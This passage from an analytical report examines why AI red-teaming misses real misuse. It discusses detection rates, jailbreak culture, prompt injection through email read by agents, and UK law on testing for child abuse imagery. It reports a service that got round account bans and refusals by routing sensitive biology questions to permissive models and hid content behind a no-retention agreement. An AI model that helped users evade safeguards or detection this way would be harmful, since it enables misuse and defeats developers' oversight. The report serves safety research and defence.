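where N is the number of people who want the help, a is the share of them who choose this developer's models, b is the share of those who ask despite the risk of refusal, and c is the share of those whom the developer detects. Five recorded cases could come from only five people, if all three shares are 1. They could also come from 1,000 people, if the shares are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.1.

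Refusals can deter people from asking or block the requests they make. The formula includes only deterrence, which lowers b and leaves no record. When the model refuses a request, the developer still has a record of it, as Anthropic did with the blocked grant application. Blocking therefore makes successful misuse rarer without necessarily making recorded attempts rarer.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
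|---|---|
| Little demand | Few requests, including blocked ones, even on models with weak safeguards and good monitoring |
| Refusals | Many blocked requests, or a fall in requests after a new safeguard with no rise elsewhere |
| Other models | A fall at one developer and a rise at another, or signs of open-weight models in criminal investigations |
| Failure to detect | Cases that a separate search finds and the usual detectors missed |

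For biology, Anthropic's 30-day search is the closest thing to a measure of demand. It found that some state-connected scientists want to use Claude for sensitive work. The findings can't be converted to a rate because Anthropic doesn't say how many users or conversations it searched. They also provide no evidence about lone extremists, who would have no connection with the institutions the search covered.

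There is better evidence that refusals change what people do. One researcher worked for weeks with models that Anthropic considers too weak for expert biology, apparently because the stronger ones blocked the requests. The safeguards reduced the help this person got but didn't stop them from seeking it. Others may have given up, but the report would not include them.

The platform for life scientists is direct evidence that people switch models. Its developer arranged for another company's model to answer requests that Claude would refuse. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the operator regained access within days and later changed the service to send sensitive biology questions straight to more permissive models. If many services do this, Claude's records could show a steep fall in biological requests while the total across all models stayed the same. AI companies could check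 by pooling their counts, but this wouldn't cover open-weight models.

Detection failures are also likely. Anthropic has agreed not to retain some customers' conversations, and the platform had used a service with such an agreement to hide its content. The classifiers let through most of the work on toxins. Anthropic would have known less about both cases if it had relied only on its biology classifier.

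Experts could estimate what detectors miss by reading a random sample of conversations, but for misuse this rare the sample would have to be impractically large. If one conversation in 10 million involved weapons work, they would need to read about 30 million to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. A developer could instead plant artificial conversations and count how many its detectors catch. This takes much less work, but it only measures how well the detectors catch the kinds of misuse that someone thought to imitate.

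The evidence for biology suggests that refusals, switching and missed cases all play some part, but it doesn't show how much underlying demand there is. Low demand is a more plausible explanation for the rarity of hateful speech, at least compared with sexual content, since the public logs could record both. Refusals may still have discouraged some people.

### Realistic threats and worst cases

Wang and colleagues think red-team research spends too much effort on the wrong problems. They want testers to start from a product's safety specification, which states what the product should and shouldn't do, and a realistic threat model, which describes who would attack it, why, and with what resources. They prioritize these over "abstract social biases or ethical principles".

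One of their reasons is that the same output can be harmful in one product and acceptable in another. A tool for novelists may need to write a bigot's dialogue, while a math tutor for children doesn't. Hate speech is also easy to find online, so a model that produces some gives a determined person little they couldn't already get. In its summary of the paper, Scale AI says that preventing biased output matters, but that manipulation of users, leaks of sensitive data and fraud are greater risks.

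Another main reason red-team results can differ from observed misuse is that real attackers face limits that tests often leave out. A developer can ban someone who keeps making harmful requests, so an attack that needs thousands of undisguised attempts may be impossible in practice. Many tests also consist of a single message, whereas real attackers can spread a request over a long conversation. Success rates can mislead too, because they depend on how many failed attempts a team makes. A team that succeeds on its first attempt and stops will report a success rate of 100%, while a team that adds 99 failed attempts will report 1%, although the model has the same weakness.

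The case for worst-case testing begins with the "evidence dilemma" described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Governments that act early may adopt measures that prove ineffective or harmful, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report discusses severity most directly in its chapter on losing control of AI systems, which notes that some experts find such scenarios implausible while others think them "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". This reasoning about severity also applies to biological weapons.

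Past frequency is a poor guide to such risks. A hypothetical attack that would kill a million people would cause an average of 1,000 deaths a year if its annual chance were one in 1,000, and 10 if its annual chance were one in 100,000. In both cases, a decade without an attack is at least 99% likely, so the record would almost certainly look the same. Ten years without an attack would rule out, with 95% confidence, only an annual chance above about 26%.

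This argument needs independent evidence for the probability, such as experiments on what a model enables people to do. Otherwise, anyone could demand a test by multiplying an invented probability by a huge number of deaths. The evidence is weak for biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it is unclear whether current evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because they usually test one tool at a time, while a real project might use several.

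The two positions are closer than they first appear. A realistic threat can be rare, and Wang and colleagues accept that one set of instructions for a biological weapon may be more serious than a hundred minor violations. They also want testers to look beyond the specification for future risks. Their argument for monitoring even partly supports worst-case testing. A developer can catch a spammer after the hundredth message because each message does little damage. But it can't rely on banning someone afterward if a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe, so testing before release matters most for some of the hazards with the fewest recorded cases.

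They disagree more about how to divide a limited budget. Someone who prioritizes realistic threats would probably move money from testing weapons requests to testing fraud, while someone who worries about worst cases would keep it where it is. Anthropic's cases suggest that part of the biology budget could serve both priorities if testers spent weeks posing as scientists with plausible projects and switched models when one refused.

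Neither position is much reason to collect thousands more requests for racist jokes. A small, regular test is easier to justify because ChatGPT's rate of hateful replies has varied a lot between models.

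## Why simulated adversaries miss some hazards

Red teams miss hazards for several reasons, which need different remedies. Better instructions might have led the 2022 crowdworkers to ask for malicious code, but the workers could not have run a network of spam accounts from one chat window, however they were instructed.

### Instructions and pay

Ganguli and colleagues told workers to make the assistant behave badly, which favored drawing out offensive remarks over requesting useful work. Scam centers ask for things like translations and desk plans, but a worker who got the assistant to produce one would have looked as if they had failed.

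The instructions influenced what the workers asked but didn't restrict it. Some asked how to make drugs or steal cars, which is closer to seeking practical help. Instructions had a stronger influence at DEF CON in 2023, where the organizers' task list led to many attempts to make models state falsehoods.

Developers often leave the goal vague on purpose, hoping to produce variety. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reviewed six exercises and found that broad goals, such as uncovering "harmful" behavior, were more common than specific ones. Vague goals didn't always produce variety, because some testers with little time kept returning to whatever risk was easiest to provoke. The review's main evidence for this is the 2022 dataset, so it isn't independent confirmation.

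Paying workers per task makes the problem worse and probably explains the templates in the 2022 data. Suppose a set of five conversations pays $10. A worker who spends 50 minutes on five new ideas earns $12 an hour, while one who reuses a template and finishes in 15 minutes earns $40 an hour. A scam with a fake company and several stages takes a long time to set up, so workers paid per task have little reason to attempt one.

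But people also repeat themselves when they aren't paid. WildChat users reused the same few jailbreaks, and many DEF CON contestants chose the credit card task. Paying by the hour might therefore help less than hoped. The 2024 DEF CON event offered prize money for written reports of flaws, which reduces the reward for speed. But this was a single event without a comparison group, so it is unclear whether the change led people to look for different hazards.

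### Breaking a limit and finishing a job

Testers and criminals also want different things from a model. In December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models (*Summon a Demon and Bind It*, 2023). The researchers started with the people most active in online discussions of jailbreaks and asked each to suggest others. The participants' jobs ranged from research scientist to game designer to inventory work at a cannabis farm. Six called the activity prompt engineering, four called it red teaming, and others preferred terms such as alchemy or spellcasting.

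The researchers used grounded theory, which builds a theory from the interviews instead of testing a hypothesis. They attached 265 tags to more than 2,000 passages, grouped the tags into 16 categories, and developed a five-part definition of red teaming. The activity is "limit-seeking", "non-malicious", and done by hand. Red teamers build on each other's results and have what the researchers call an alchemist mindset, trying things without much of a plan. Their strongest motives were curiosity and fun, along with some concern about the harm that models could do.

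One participant explained limit-seeking by saying that prompt engineering means getting a model to do what you want, while red teaming means getting it to do something you want that "its creators did not want". When participants used models for ordinary purposes, they cared whether the output was useful or saved them time, but they didn't judge their attacks that way. Their most common metaphor for the model was a fortress, with walls to get around and guards to bypass.

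A criminal usually does care whether the output is useful, because malware has to run and a scam message has to persuade its recipient. Much recorded misuse doesn't count as an attack under the participant's definition. OpenAI wants ChatGPT to translate messages, so a scammer who asks for a translation hasn't crossed any limit, and a tester looking for limits has no reason to try it.

Contests can strengthen the focus on limits. In HackAPrompt, a competition that Inie and colleagues discuss, the objective was almost always to make the model output "I have been PWNED" (gamers' slang for "defeated"). The contest produced many tactics but would have revealed very little about hazards, because that sentence is harmless.

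The interviews are weaker evidence about today's professional red teams, which barely existed at the time. The label "non-malicious" is also partly a matter of definition, because the researchers studied people who shared their attacks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to admit to anything illegal. The 2022 crowdworkers were another group, who worked for pay. The idea that all these testers think alike is a guess, but it is plausible wherever an organizer counts successful attacks.

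Looking for a model's limits simulates misuse well when the user wants only the forbidden output. Someone who used WildChat's most popular jailbreak to get an erotic story had what they wanted as soon as the model produced it, and a tester would have stopped at the same point.

For other hazards, an older idea of red teaming may work better. Feffer and colleagues report that by the 1960s the US military used the term for modeling the Soviet Union's behavior. A team like that has to work out what its opponent is trying to achieve. An AI red team that did the same for a scam center would ask for the schedules and translations too, and would judge whether the results were good enough to use.

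### One session with nobody to deceive

Even a tester who thinks exactly like a scammer has no real victims. In the crowdsourced exercises that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, the organizers limited the time for each participant or task. A real operation may have dozens of accounts, a website, paying customers and months to correct its mistakes. One of the review's questions for organizers is whether the testers' resources "realistically mirror those of the adversary". A short chat is a fairly realistic simulation of how someone would seek a racist joke, but not of how a fraud ring would operate.

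Testing single conversations misses hazards that exist only across accounts or customers, such as search-engine spam, illicit distillation and the dating apps that passed Claude off as real people. It also misses weaknesses in a developer's defenses. In a hypothetical example, a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary translation requests and flags scammers' requests at the same rate, because the texts look alike. A fraud ring and an honest translation agency with 2,000 conversations each would then both produce about 20 flags. Testing the classifier on more single conversations wouldn't help the developer tell them apart. The developer would need to compare the accounts' payment details, connections and working hours, and testing that ability requires several accounts.

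Organizers can simulate some of the real-world conditions that red-team exercises lack. When testers hide instructions in an email that an AI agent will read, the exercise has an attacker, a tool and a victim. Testers could also give a model a simulated dating app, although the simulated customers would not lose money or become attached to anyone.

In a more ambitious test, staff would run an imitation spam network from several accounts for a month without warning the company's investigators. This would measure whether the investigators noticed the network and how long they took, which can't be learned from a collection of bad replies. Making an exercise longer isn't enough on its own, since the 2025 contest held by UK AISI and Gray Swan lasted a month but participants spent it on 44 fixed targets.

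### Testers who are not at risk

A tester who plays a deluded user doesn't hold the delusion, so the test doesn't show whether the model's replies would make a real user more deluded. Similarly, a tester who gets a model to write a persuasive scam message doesn't find out whether it would fool a lonely pensioner.

People who volunteer to attack models are also an unusual group. Inie and colleagues approached 12 people who weren't men, and only four agreed to an interview. None of the 2022 crowdworkers who answered the survey were under 25. Testers may be slower to think of harms that mostly happen to other people, such as a classmate turning a girl's photo into a sexual image. Feffer and colleagues suggest that organizers write down their team's possible blind spots before testing starts.

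Personal experience matters less when the harm is visible in a single reply. A psychiatrist can recognize a reply that encourages a delusion without having experienced psychosis, and clinicians reviewed such replies for OpenAI in 2025. Gradual harm is much harder to test. Recruiting people in a crisis would expose them to the danger the test is meant to prevent, so developers have to learn about gradual harm mainly by monitoring real use or following consenting users over time.

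### Products that change after the test

Four of the six exercises in Feffer and colleagues' review apparently consisted of a single round. A single round covers only the product as it exists at the time. For example, a test of xAI's @Grok account when it first began generating images would have missed the photo editing that came later.

In the other two exercises, on GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing Chat, the developers used the results of early rounds to choose what to examine next. This is sensible when time is limited, but it can cause later rounds to miss the same hazards as the early ones. If the first round turns up hundreds of insults and no fraud, the team has less reason to look for fraud in the second.

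Changes in products don't explain every gap, since malicious code and spam were already possible in 2022. Repeating the 2022 exercise today with the same instructions and a much stronger model might well produce another large cluster of racist remarks.

### Tests that the law forbids

Criminal law hinders red-teaming for child sexual abuse material. Many countries ban making or possessing it, and where the law makes no exception for testing, the ban applies to safety testers too. A red-team attempt usually counts as successful when the model produces the forbidden output, so a successful attempt here would create an illegal image, and keeping that image as evidence could be a further offense.

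The UK's ban covers images made with AI. The government explained in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) that companies were "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they tested whether a model could produce such images. They therefore couldn't find out when a safeguard had failed or check that a repair had worked. The government said the same of extreme pornography and of intimate images made without consent.

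*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) describes a legal change that the UK government announced on November 12, 2025. The change would let ministers authorize AI developers and charities to test models. These charities include the Internet Watch Foundation, which works to get abuse images removed from the internet. The government called the change one of the first measures of its kind in the world, which suggests that developers in most other countries have no such legal protection.

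The bill then before Parliament already included a power to investigate image generators intended for abuse. The amendment extended that power to testing whether any technology could be used to make illegal material. According to Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), Lord Hanson presented the government's amendments to the House of Lords later that month.

The bill became law on April 29, 2026, as the law firm DWF notes in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which deals with testing, has been in force since June 29. But the section doesn't itself allow anyone to test anything. It lets the Secretary of State, meaning a senior government minister, create legal defenses for authorized testers through regulations. Several steps have to follow:

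1. The minister consults the Scottish and Northern Irish authorities on matters within their powers.
2. Both houses of Parliament approve the draft regulations.
3. The minister authorizes particular testers, which doesn't require a vote.

It is unclear whether ministers have completed any of these steps. Until they complete all of them, a developer has no more protection under section 111 than before the announcement.

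The regulations can set conditions for testers, charge them fees and make breaking the conditions a crime punishable by a fine. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect the researchers' well-being. Leaks are a concern because an authorized tester could end up with a collection of illegal images that would be dangerous if stolen.

The defense could cover more than images of children. The Act's list of offenses includes making a fake intimate image of an adult and possessing written guidance on how to abuse children, so ministers could authorize tests of chatbots as well as image generators. The list has no terrorism offenses, so a tester who faced legal risk over terrorist instructions would need some other protection.

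The Act also creates an offense of making, possessing or supplying an AI model adapted to produce child abuse images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (May 2026), such models were not yet illegal, although any abuse images made with them were. In late August, the official text of the Act still listed the new offense as not in force. Someone could therefore own a model built for abuse without committing this offense, while a developer testing an ordinary model's safeguards risked breaking the law if one failed.

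Even with regulations in place, the defense would permit testing without requiring it, so a developer that would rather not know what its model can do could choose not to apply. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that the government was asked in January 2026 to consider making such tests mandatory. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners had also called for more action when the government announced the measure. Independent researchers without authorization would still be at risk, and a UK defense wouldn't protect a tester from prosecution under another country's law.

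Red-team data therefore provide very little evidence of how easily image models produce this material, but other records show that people are making it. From January to October 2025, the IWF acted on 426 reports of AI-generated abuse material, up from 199 in the same months of 2024. Each report is a web page that may contain many images, and the number of individual images and videos fell from 6,459 to 5,560 over the same period. The government's headline used the number of reports, which makes the problem appear to have doubled.

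The IWF assessed 6,310 AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026, up from just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *UK Strikes Back Against AI Child Abuse With Tough New Rules* (2026). The 2025 figure apparently excludes the 3,443 videos the IWF found that year. These counts depend partly on how hard the IWF's analysts looked.

Developers can test some safeguards without making illegal images. For example, they can check whether a filter blocks a request before it reaches the image model, although this doesn't show what the model would do if a request got through. The law is also a poor excuse for not testing how Grok handles photos of adults, because an xAI employee could have given Grok their own photo and asked it to remove their clothes.

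### Remedies with and without results

Few of the proposed remedies have been through a test that could show they work. The table covers the main ones.

| Remedy | Hazards it might reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Testers with expertise | Biology, computer crime, copyright | Past exercises suggest a benefit, but without a fair comparison |
| Scenarios based on threat-intelligence reports | Fraud, surveillance, weapons purchasing | Mostly a recommendation |
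| Long exercises with several accounts | Spam networks, resale of access | Apparently no published results |
| Deployment simulation (new replies to real conversations) | Failures in everyday use | Measured against failure rates after release |
| Authorized tests for illegal images | Child abuse images, fake intimate images | A legal power, with no known results |

Feffer and colleagues report that expert teams prioritized different risks than crowdworkers did and explored them in more detail. But the experts also had more time and fewer limits on computing power, and developers sometimes gave them versions of the model without safeguards. The review can't separate the effect of knowledge from the effect of these advantages. A fair comparison would give some lay testers a month with the unguarded model and some experts an hour with the public version.

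If time proved to matter most, developers could improve their crowdsourced exercises cheaply by asking for fewer, longer attempts. Expertise would probably still be essential in biology.

Basing scenarios on real cases would correct testers' habit of asking only for things that sound bad. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI want red teams to start from realistic attackers, and threat-intelligence reports describe such attackers in detail. A tester could play a procurement manager under trade sanctions, with a week's worth of ordinary emails to write. But a red team that relied on published cases would mainly learn to imitate criminals who had already been caught.

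OpenAI's 2025 mental health tests are the closest thing to a trial of this idea. They suggest that a company can handle a problem better once it has noticed it, but they provide little evidence that scenarios uncover new problems.

The best-measured remedy is deployment simulation. In OpenAI's trial, it predicted changes in failure rates better than difficult prompts did. It also avoids several causes of blind spots, because the users weren't paid to attack the model and some really were in distress.

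The remedy with the strongest results looks for bad replies, so it does little about fraud, surveillance software and other misuse that consists of useful work. For those, a developer has to test its investigators as well as its model, and the imitation spam network is a better starting point.

Developers could also have language models do the red teaming, which avoids the boredom and hourly pay of human testers. Feffer and colleagues note that these systems need a classifier to recognize harmful replies, and that developers train such classifiers on existing datasets, which cover only certain types of offensive language. An automated tester rewarded by such a classifier can make millions of attempts without trying requests whose harm the classifier can't recognize, such as a request for a desk plan.
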